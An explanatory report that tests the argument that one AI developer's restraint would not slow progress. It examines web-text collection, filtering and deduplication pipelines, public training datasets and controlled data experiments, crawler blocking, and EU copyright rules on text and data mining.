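# Can many actors build comparable language models, and would one developer's restraint slow progress?

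## The argument and what "comparable" means

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. A small number of companies build the most capable ones, and many people inside those companies now worry about how fast the work is going. A common argument is that one company holding back for the sake of safety would not slow progress, because the raw material is text from the web, the tools for collecting it are free, and somebody else would soon build much the same thing. This argument combines several claims, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

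### How a language model is made

Developers need three inputs: data, computing power and know-how.

The training data are text, mostly from the web. Data-gathering tools are the software and public archives that developers use to crawl the web and to extract, filter and deduplicate its text. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across the whole collection. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its behaviour) to make better predictions more likely. In post-training, developers turn this predictor of text into an assistant or an agent by training it further on worked examples, on people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks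 with checkable results such as mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Pretraining a large model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, staff and computing.

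Know-how covers everything that money for chips does not buy directly, such as which text to discard, how to design the model, how to keep a run going across thousands of machines, and what to do in post-training. Some of it is in published papers and code, and some is in employees' heads. Diffusion is the spread of models, data, code and methods from the actors who first had them to others. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, even if its developer has not published the data and code behind it. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

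The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. The leader is the developer at the frontier, a follower is one that reaches the same capability later, and the lag is how much later the follower reaches it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Tools for gathering web text are public and cheap.
2. The text they yield is good enough to train a capable model.
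3. The compute for a given capability becomes affordable over time.
4. The know-how spreads.
5. So many actors can build comparable systems.
6. Enough of those actors want to build them, and will not hold back.
7. They can advance without the leader going first.
8. So one developer's restraint would not slow progress.

This argument has no single author, and people usually state only part of it, most often the conclusion. An essay in TIME describes the popular form, in which someone less responsible will sprint ahead if "we" do not. By July 2026 the idea was common inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among American developers that the pace might soon require a slowdown, and a belief that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then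 signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September executives and researchers were still asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

The most careful statement from a developer is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the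 careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic's claim is about who would be in front and how safe the result would be, so it doesn't endorse (8). If the careful developer dropped out, progress could be slower and still more dangerous. Anthropic's reasoning needs a few competitors close behind, but it doesn't need anything like (1) or (2), because such competitors have their own data and engineers. Whether a university group can download a web crawl hardly matters to two rivals already near the frontier. So the public tools, which give the argument much of its intuitive force, may do little to support (8).

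Premise (6) also deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the idea that a valuable technology must arrive on schedule because somebody will always want it. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Human cloning would presumably be worth money to someone, yet countries have largely left it alone without any explicit agreement. These cases show that incentives can be weaker than they look from outside, but they are less relevant to language models today, because companies are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in them. Nearly everyone has also abstained from cloning, whereas (8) concerns a world in which one developer abstains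 and the rest carry on.

People who make the argument usually leave (7) unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Even if every follower can reproduce whatever the leader did last year, and is eager to, a leader that stops will also slow the followers down if they depend on it to show them what works. This report calls that dependence "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. Drafting covers all the gains from coming second: distillation, published methods, ideas that someone else has already proved, and cheaper second-hand data. Distillation is the clearest case. It needs an existing teacher model, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers cannot use it directly to advance the state of the art, though it can speed up the spread of existing capabilities.

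People tend to support (5) by citing successful reproductions. In every reproduction, by definition, somebody else went first, so we can learn very little about (7) from even a long list of them.

### Three senses of "comparable"

The word "comparable" in (5) can mean at least three things. A system may equal a named older model (*reproduction*). Its developer may stay within some fixed lag of the frontier as the frontier moves (*keeping pace*). Or its developer may be able to reach new capabilities before anyone else does (*pioneering*).

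A simple model from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) helps distinguish these senses. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. Hardware converts the dollars into *h(i)* operations, and training methods convert the operations into performance, so that *p = a(h(i))*. Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the same *i* yields a higher *p* each year. This is the performance effect, and it benefits all developers, including the largest spenders. The same improvements also lower the price of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it, which is the access effect.

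If two developers differ only in budget, the one with less money will eventually reach any given level of performance, but the one with more will always get there first. Premise (3) is the access effect, and it can hold forever without any new developer being the first to reach a level of performance.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares equally in better chips and methods, and that nobody uses an AI model that someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are strong. In practice, the largest spenders have raised their budgets fastest and keep some of their discoveries to themselves, which widens the gap. Open-weight releases narrow it. A performance ceiling would also narrow it, because the leader would stall once more compute added little of use, while others caught up.

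Reproducing an older model can cost far less than building a leading one. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a note by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who had beaten GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training, for about $73. That 600-fold fall in cost over seven years is strong evidence that past models can be reproduced. Yet a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a million times as much, although the comparison is rough because the larger figure includes data and staff. The result suggests that someone with $73 can now match a leading model from 2019, but not that they could reach a capability no one has reached before.

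Different conclusions need different senses of "comparable". To argue that nobody can permanently keep an old model's abilities out of general circulation, it is enough to show that others can reproduce them, and premises (1) to (4) are the right sort of support. To argue that withholding a new model gives the world only a few extra months, one must show that others are keeping pace and quantify their lag. Claim (8) is more demanding, because it requires someone other than the restrained developer to do the pioneering work about as early as that developer would have.

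A defender of (8) might reply that keeping pace is close enough. If a follower is always six months behind and the leader stops, the follower catches up six months later and carries on, so the world loses six months only once. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the follower would progress at the same speed without a leader, which is (7) again. It also concedes a six-month delay, which may or may not be worth having. Grace complains of a habit of treating any pause that cannot last forever as if it lasted no time at all.

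### Three kinds of restraint

"Restraint" is also a loose word in (8). It covers a developer's choice to delay or stop training, release or publication for safety, and these choices have different effects on followers.

A developer that withholds a release trains the model but keeps it in-house. The frontier has still moved because the capability exists, but outsiders cannot use the model or distil from it. A developer that withholds publication does not disclose how it built the model, whether or not it releases the model itself. Grace counts this among the ways one laboratory can slow the others.

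OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 but published details of its architecture, data and algorithms. In 2023, it sold access to GPT-4 while disclosing almost none of that information. Pilz and colleagues attribute frontier developers' growing secrecy to competitive advantage as well as fear of misuse, so withholding a method is not always restraint in the sense used here. They expect unpublished methods to spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Premise (4) concerns how quickly that happens.

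The remaining kind of restraint is not training, which is the only kind that stops the developer's own contribution to the frontier. Its effect depends heavily on how far ahead the developer is. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer uses its margin to work on safety without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it slows or stops even though others will pass it. Burning a lead gives the developer only as much time as it is ahead. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he writes for himself, and the company's policy promises this type of restraint. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can do something like automate its own research staff, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment as needed until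 it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Such a promise would make little sense if (8) held without qualification, because a leader's delay would then achieve nothing. Dropping out is harder to assess. Carlsmith observes that the remaining developers still pose the risks that the departing developer was trying to avoid. How fast they progress depends on how much of their earlier speed came from following that developer.

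## How web text is collected and turned into training data

Premises (1) and (2), that the tools for gathering web text are public and that the text is good enough, are the easiest parts of the argument to check. Several groups have published their code and described every step from raw web page to finished training file, including some of their mistakes.

### From web page to training text

Most of these groups start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and gives its archive away. A crawler is a program that fetches a page, collects the links on it and then fetches the linked pages. Common Crawl releases the results as dated snapshots, about 100 of them by mid-2024. Running a crawler at this scale takes money and expertise. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own. Other groups can use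 Common Crawl instead, but they then depend on its choice of pages. Later filtering cannot recover a page that the crawler never fetched, as Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, documented a full pipeline for its Olmo 3 models. The pipeline began with 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents and finished with 9.7 billion documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

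**Extraction.** A snapshot stores each page as HTML, which mixes the text with menus, adverts and footers. Common Crawl also supplies plain-text versions, called WET files, but these keep much of the clutter. Two free tools, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, do better. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on the output of each method and averaged its scores on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The average was 20.7 with the WET files, 24.1 with Resiliparse and 24.5 with Trafilatura. That is a large difference for a change in extraction method, and several well-known datasets had used the WET files. Resiliparse runs eight times faster than Trafilatura, and the Olmo team chose it.

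**Rules and language.** Ettinger and colleagues next removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites. They dropped pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves heavily or contained stock spam phrases. They then used fastText, a free text-classification library, to identify each page's language, and kept the English pages. After a last set of sentence-level rules, 38.8 billion documents remained, so this stage had removed about 85% of the total. Hugging Face, which hosts many public models and datasets, has a library called Datatrove that performs similar steps.

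Penedo and colleagues, who built the FineWeb dataset at Hugging Face, chose their filtering rules by experiment. One older rule, which deletes every line that does not end in punctuation, improved scores on one test more than any other single rule. It also removed about 30% of the text, so they looked for rules that would remove less. They computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same web snapshot and picked 16 possible cut-offs where the two versions differed. They then trained models to test each cut-off and kept three. These remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules cut about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

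The Olmo team also removed duplicates from its web text. Exact duplicates made up 67% of the remaining documents, and removing them left 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, left 9.8 billion. The team published Duplodocus, a tool that removes both kinds. A further procedure deleted long passages that recurred across pages, which accounted for 14% of the remaining text.

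**Quality classification.** Many pages that pass the filtering rules are still poor training material, so developers train a classifier on examples of good and ordinary text and use it to score every page. The Olmo team's good examples included instructions with answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Its classifiers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality.

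Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those ratings. Scoring all of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Pages that scored 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. The method takes little computing, but it relies on a capable model that somebody else has already trained, so developers build on each other's work as early as the data-cleaning stage.

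**Mixing.** Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and fitted a statistical model to predict test scores from the proportions. They chose the mixture with the best predicted score, subject to limits on repetition. They also repeated the best web pages and left out the worst. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. The final mixture was 76% Common Crawl text, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, and the rest was mostly mathematical web pages and papers.

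### Deduplication in detail

Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns each page into a number and gives identical pages the same number. Near-copies are harder to find because changing a single word changes the number, and checking every pair among ten billion pages would take about 50 billion billion comparisons. The usual solution is MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997.

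A page of 879 words contains 875 overlapping runs of five consecutive words. Suppose another site republishes it with 25 widely scattered words changed. Each change alters five runs, so the two versions share 750 runs, and each has 125 that the other lacks. That makes 1,000 distinct runs in all, assuming that no run occurs twice within a version. The similarity *s* is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs, so here *s* = 750/1,000 = 0.75.

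The next step is to apply a hash function to every run, which in effect gives each one a random number, and to record the smallest number for each page. The two pages have the same smallest number only if the run with the lowest number among all 1,000 is one of the 750 they share. The probability of that is 0.75, which equals *s*. Comparing one number per page therefore gives some information about how similar the pages are, and using more hash functions gives more.

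Penedo and colleagues use 112 hash functions, arranged in *b* = 14 bands of *r* = 8. They treat two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The probability follows in four steps:

1. All eight numbers in a given band agree with probability *s^r* = 0.75^8 ≈ 0.100.
2. That band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − 0.100 = 0.900.
3. All 14 bands fail with probability 0.900^14 ≈ 0.23.
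4. At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − *s^r*)^*b* ≈ 0.77.

The pipeline would catch this copy about three times in four. The same formula gives a 5% chance of detection at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and almost 99% at 0.85. The bands also make the search practical, because a computer can sort pages by the eight numbers in each band and compare only those whose eight numbers all match. It then groups linked pages into clusters and keeps one page from each.

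RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, used 450 bands of 20 hashes. By the formula, this setting would match only about 30% of pairs at a similarity of 0.7, so its cutoff is sharper, but it needs 80 times as many hashes. Penedo and colleagues judged that the extra precision was not worth the extra computation.

How they removed duplicates mattered much more. They first deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, working back from the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the result was barely better than one trained without deduplication. To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had deleted, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The deleted text produced the better model, and the kept text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly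 formatted pages. When they deduplicated each snapshot separately instead, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got clearly better models.

One plausible explanation is that good pages stay online and people copy them, while a page that turns up only once in ten years is often junk. Ettinger and colleagues likewise treat the number of copies as a weak sign of quality. They still deduplicate across all snapshots, but then repeat the best pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb pipeline to many languages, also uses the number of duplicates to decide what to repeat.

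This bears on premise (1), because a team that had the right free software and followed the obvious procedure would have discarded its higher-quality data. The Hugging Face team noticed the problem only because it could afford to train models on both the data it kept and the data it discarded. It then published the finding, so later teams can avoid the mistake.

### The public datasets

A new developer may not need to collect and process web text, because others have published the resulting datasets online. C4, which Google researchers created in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot, was one of the first large public collections. The Pile followed in 2020 and combined 22 sources, including books, papers and code, to make up for the poor quality of web text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) challenged the need for these other sources by presenting a dataset built from web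 pages alone. Public datasets have since grown much larger.

| Dataset | Year | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 172 billion | One snapshot, with rule-based cleaning |
| The Pile | 2020 | 340 billion | 22 sources, including one snapshot |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 500 billion | Web pages only |
| RedPajama-v2 | 2023 | 30 trillion | 84 snapshots, with quality labels |
| Dolma | 2024 | 3 trillion | Web pages, papers, code and books |
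| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion | 96 snapshots |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 1.3 trillion | Educational pages from FineWeb |
| DCLM-Pool | 2024 | 240 trillion | All snapshots before 2023, unfiltered |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | The best pages in DCLM-Pool |
| Common Pile, after cleaning | 2025 | about 460 billion | 30 sources in the public domain or under open licences |
| Dolma 3 | 2025 | 9.3 trillion | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and mathematics |

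Token counts, such as Li and colleagues' figures of 160 billion for C4 and 300 billion for The Pile, are only roughly comparable because they depend on how software splits text into tokens. Counts also differ greatly between raw and cleaned text. DCLM-Baseline has less than 2% as many tokens as the pool of 240 trillion tokens it came from, so the size of the pool is little indication of how much good text is available.

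Unlike the other datasets, the Common Pile contains only text that anyone may reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a capable model needs unlicensed text, at a time when many sites block crawlers and many rights holders are suing AI companies. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, they collected eight terabytes of patents, court decisions, research papers, code, old books and other text. Cleaning reduced this to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at four bytes each.

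The Allen Institute released Dolma 3, the data collection used to train Olmo 3, as both a 9.3-trillion-token pool and the 5.9-trillion-token mixture it drew from that pool for pretraining. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, publishes its own refined version of Common Crawl, called Nemotron-CC. In a later stage of training, Olmo 3's developers also used about 5 billion tokens from a 487-billion-token pool of questions and answers in Nvidia's Nemotron data. That text is synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote it.

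In 2026 groups were still reworking Common Crawl. *CuraWeb* (2026) starts with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of the archive and keeps 39.1 billion after language filtering, exact deduplication and a blocklist, before any selection for quality. Other groups have reused existing datasets. More than 95% of the 3.9-trillion-token mixture in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Olmo 3, is web text, almost all of it from DCLM-Baseline. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully public training run. Its developers combined four existing collections into a mixture of about 450 billion tokens, applied three simple filters and did no deduplication of their own.

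Premise (1) is therefore true for anyone who wants a few trillion tokens of reasonably clean English, and they may need to do little more than download them.

### Experiments that change only the data

Premise (2) is harder to test because two models rarely differ in their data alone. A better score may come from better text, more compute or a better training method. Three projects addressed this by changing the dataset while keeping the model, the training method and the number of tokens the same or nearly the same.

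The DataComp-LM project is the largest of the three. Li and colleagues, from more than twenty universities, institutes and companies, set up a public competition with five sizes of experiment, using models from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Entrants choose the data, and the organisers fix everything else. The group ran 416 baseline experiments. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 138 billion training tokens, the average score on the 22 tests was 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. A trained quality filter then raised the average to 41.0, which is 4.1 points above RefinedWeb. The gap between the best and worst of the four older datasets was only 2.7 points.

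The best filter was a simple fastText classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. It beat several more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was useful. The choice of examples of good text made a large difference. The score was 41.0 with instructions and simple explanations, 35.7 with Wikipedia, and 34.7 with OpenWebText2, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. People's judgements of quality were of limited use in picking out good training text. Adding Wikipedia, books and code to the web pages improved the older datasets but slightly harmed the new one.

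Li and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and on FineWeb-Edu. After about 280 billion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model scored 50.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3%. That gap probably overstates the difference in data quality, because small models tend to stay near 25%, the score from guessing, for some time before they improve. The FineWeb-Edu model was still at 26.3% after half as many tokens. Better data makes the improvement start sooner, which explains some of the gap. On the broader average of 22 tests, the gap at 280 billion tokens was smaller, at 48.9 against 41.9.

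Penedo and colleagues worked with smaller models but tested more steps individually. They trained more than 70 models of 1.71 billion parameters on either 28 billion or 350 billion tokens. For each version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. Each stage of the pipeline improved the results. Selecting educational pages then raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The experiments took an estimated 80,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost $160,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use for their own costs.

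Kandpal and colleagues used almost the same design to test openly licensed text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets and averaged their scores on seven tests. Their cleaned dataset, Comma, scored 40.8, compared with 36.2 to 37.6 for earlier openly licensed collections, 39.6 for The Pile and 43.7 for FineWeb. Comma roughly matched FineWeb on academic knowledge but did much worse on everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an ordinary situation, Comma scored 39.9 and FineWeb 48.2. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that this is because patents and research papers contain little casual writing about hobbies, sport and daily life, which helps on this test.

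These experiments show that public recipes have improved a great deal, that anyone can measure the improvement, and that a follower can do much of this work with little compute. A 1.4-billion-parameter model ranked datasets in an order that closely matched the ranking from a model five times larger (the correlation was 0.96). Even a 412-million-parameter model, which takes 26 hours to train on a single H100, gave a correlation of 0.84.

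I would not extend these results very far beyond the scale at which the teams tested them.

The controlled runs stop at 7 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. Strict filtering has no downside at that size, because a team that needs 280 billion tokens can discard 90% of its pages and still have plenty left, whereas a team that needs 30 trillion tokens would run short.

### How close public recipes come to closed ones

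None of the three projects could include a closed laboratory's data, so the comparison with closed models is looser. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with added public code and mathematics. It scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public but whose data are not, scored 66.2% after training on 15 trillion tokens with 6.6 times as much compute. Their averages across the 22 tests were almost equal, at 57.1 for Li and colleagues' model and 57.6 for Llama 3 8B.

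A small model gains less and less from each extra trillion tokens, so much of Llama 3's additional compute may have improved it very little. The result therefore does not establish that the public data were better, token for token. The public dataset also had an advantage on MMLU. *OLMoE* (2024) reports a similar gain from using DCLM-Baseline and attributes it to the dataset's developers having tuned their choices on MMLU and similar tests. Leaked exam questions do not seem to explain the gain, since the score did not fall when Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could detect. They acknowledge that their models were weaker at code and mathematics. Two other models with undisclosed data, Qwen-2 and Phi-3, were further ahead on MMLU, at 71.9% and 69.9%.

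The evidence that older models can be reproduced is stronger. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat Llama 2 7B by five points on MMLU and nearly matched its average on a broader set of tests, using a seventh of the compute. Even openly licensed text is enough to match the first Llama. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of it, repeating many sources up to six times. Their model averaged 54.7 across eleven tests, against 53.4 for Llama 1 at the same size and token count. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 71.3 on the same tests, but it was trained on 36 times as many tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the quality of its data.

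In a more recent comparison, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored 70.9%. Qwen was ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 67.3% to 57.5%, and on a coding test by 90.2% to 83.3%. Olmo 3 was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Post-training affects all these scores, so they don't isolate the effect of the web text. They show that a developer can publish all its data and still come close to a strong open-weight model of the same size, though neither model was at the frontier.

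There is very little evidence about the data used to train frontier models. Penedo and colleagues describe the curation of pretraining data as a closely guarded trade secret, and even developers that release their weights usually describe their data only in outline. A leading laboratory's private data might be worth years of progress or hardly anything. The laboratory could settle this by training one model on its own collection and an identical model on FineWeb or Dolma 3. No one else could run that experiment, and no leading laboratory has published such a result.

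Outsiders can still infer the direction of the gap, because leading laboratories can also download FineWeb, read the papers that explain it, and adopt any public recipe that is better than their own. Public datasets therefore raise the minimum quality of everyone's data, but they give a follower no advantage over a leader that keeps up with public work. Pilz and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for cheaper compute.

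Premise (2) is thus well supported if "capable" means equal to a good model from a year or two earlier, but largely untested if it means equal to the current best. The supply of good text is also limited. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Reaching that total with DCLM-Baseline alone would take more than nine passes through it, and Ettinger and colleagues note that returns diminish rapidly once a model has seen the same document more than a handful of times. A developer training at that scale has to accept worse pages, repeat good ones past the point where they help much, or find text that Common Crawl does not have.

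## Training data that a web crawl does not supply

Trillions of tokens of clean English are free to download, but a critic of premises (1) and (2) can reply that access to this text no longer distinguishes a good model from a mediocre one. Many of the best websites now block crawlers, and the supply of public text is finite. The most serious problem for the argument is that much of the data for post-training never appears on the web, so developers have to buy it or collect it from their own customers.

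### Websites that block AI crawlers

Site owners usually ask crawlers to stay out with robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers that should not fetch some or all of the site. The convention dates from 1994. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, points out that nothing on the server enforces it. Blocking AI crawlers became common only after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey the file.

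*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 of the web domains in the training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these datasets came from sites that completely barred at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. By April 2024, the share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. A site counted as restricted even if it barred only one crawler, so the share closed to each developer was smaller. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.9% for Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer.

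Later measurements vary widely with the choice of sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot in September 2025 and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl. Among the top thousand, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers ordinary websites, using an October 2026 crawl of 3.4 million sites in five European countries. In that crawl, 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones opted out of AI training. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports that 41.3% of the sites it tracks block Common Crawl.

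Popular, professionally run sites block crawlers far more often than small ones do. A good pipeline discards most pages anyway, so the damage depends on whether the blocked pages would have survived filtering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found that over 20% of the tokens gathered before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. They also scored random samples of every FineWeb release since 2015 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and the share of tokens good enough for FineWeb-Edu had still risen, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

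Journalism has fared worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with a strong record of factual reporting block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a poor record. The more reliable outlets' share of FineWeb's tokens fell from 0.46% in the first release of 2020 to 0.26% in the first release of 2025. A classifier trained to recognise educational pages could easily miss this kind of loss.

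Measuring blocking with Common Crawl's own records also undercounts it, because sites that bar the crawler rarely enter those records. Lawenda checked the size of this error with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the official Slovak registry. Of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list, 4.78% opted out, compared with 2.94% of the sites on it.

Many site owners did not choose to opt out. One template from Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops, accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Lawenda found that opt-outs set by a platform as the default reach 60% to 95% of its sites, while those that owners must switch on reach at most 2.1%. A few companies could therefore opt a large part of the web out, or back in, by changing a default setting.

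### Default blocking and paid access

Cloudflare is the company best placed to block AI crawlers. About a fifth of websites use its network, which sits between a site and its visitors and can refuse a crawler's requests. In July 2025 it began to block AI training crawlers by default on new domains. It also proposed "pay-per-crawl", under which a site charges a crawler for access.

Site owners had a clear reason to complain, because a search engine sends readers to the pages it copies, whereas a chatbot often answers the question itself. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

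Cloudflare has since refined its defaults. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that from 15 September 2026 new domains would block training crawlers, and agents acting for a user, on pages that carry advertisements, but would still admit search crawlers. A customer who blocks training now also blocks any crawler that combines training with search, including Google's, unless the customer opts out of that change. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* reports that the new defaults are in force. These blocks do not appear in robots.txt, so the surveys above miss them.

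Some publishers have used blocking to get AI companies to pay them. Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* quotes the chief executive of People Inc, a large American magazine publisher, who says that AI companies negotiate once they cannot take the content for free. His company had blocked almost every AI crawler except OpenAI's, because it has a deal with OpenAI, and Google's, because Google used one crawler for both search and AI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* among the papers that allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others. Pay-per-crawl is still in closed testing, so most of this trade is still done through private contracts between large companies.

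### What the law permits

A crawler that ignores robots.txt may or may not be breaking the law, depending on where it operates and what it copies.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to those works. Rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving that use, for instance in a machine-readable form for material online. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

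Lawenda's review of the cases shows that the details are unsettled. Courts disagree about whether a sentence in ordinary language is "machine-readable". In 2024, a Dutch court decided that a robots.txt file barring only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient reservation. This matters because most opt-outs of this kind name individual crawlers.

Courts have also disagreed about whether the exception covers training at all. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's public database of judgments, the court held that song lyrics memorised by a model are copies, and that the exception covers assembling a training set but not training the model. The ruling was first-instance, and Förster (2026), a German law professor, noted in April that an appeal was pending.

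Advocate General Maciej Szpunar has since taken the opposite view. In November 2026 he advised the EU's Court of Justice, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, that Article 4 usually permits training. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), one of his conditions is that developers must not draw on obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. His opinion does not bind the court, though the court often follows such advice. He also considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, so the judges might not answer them.

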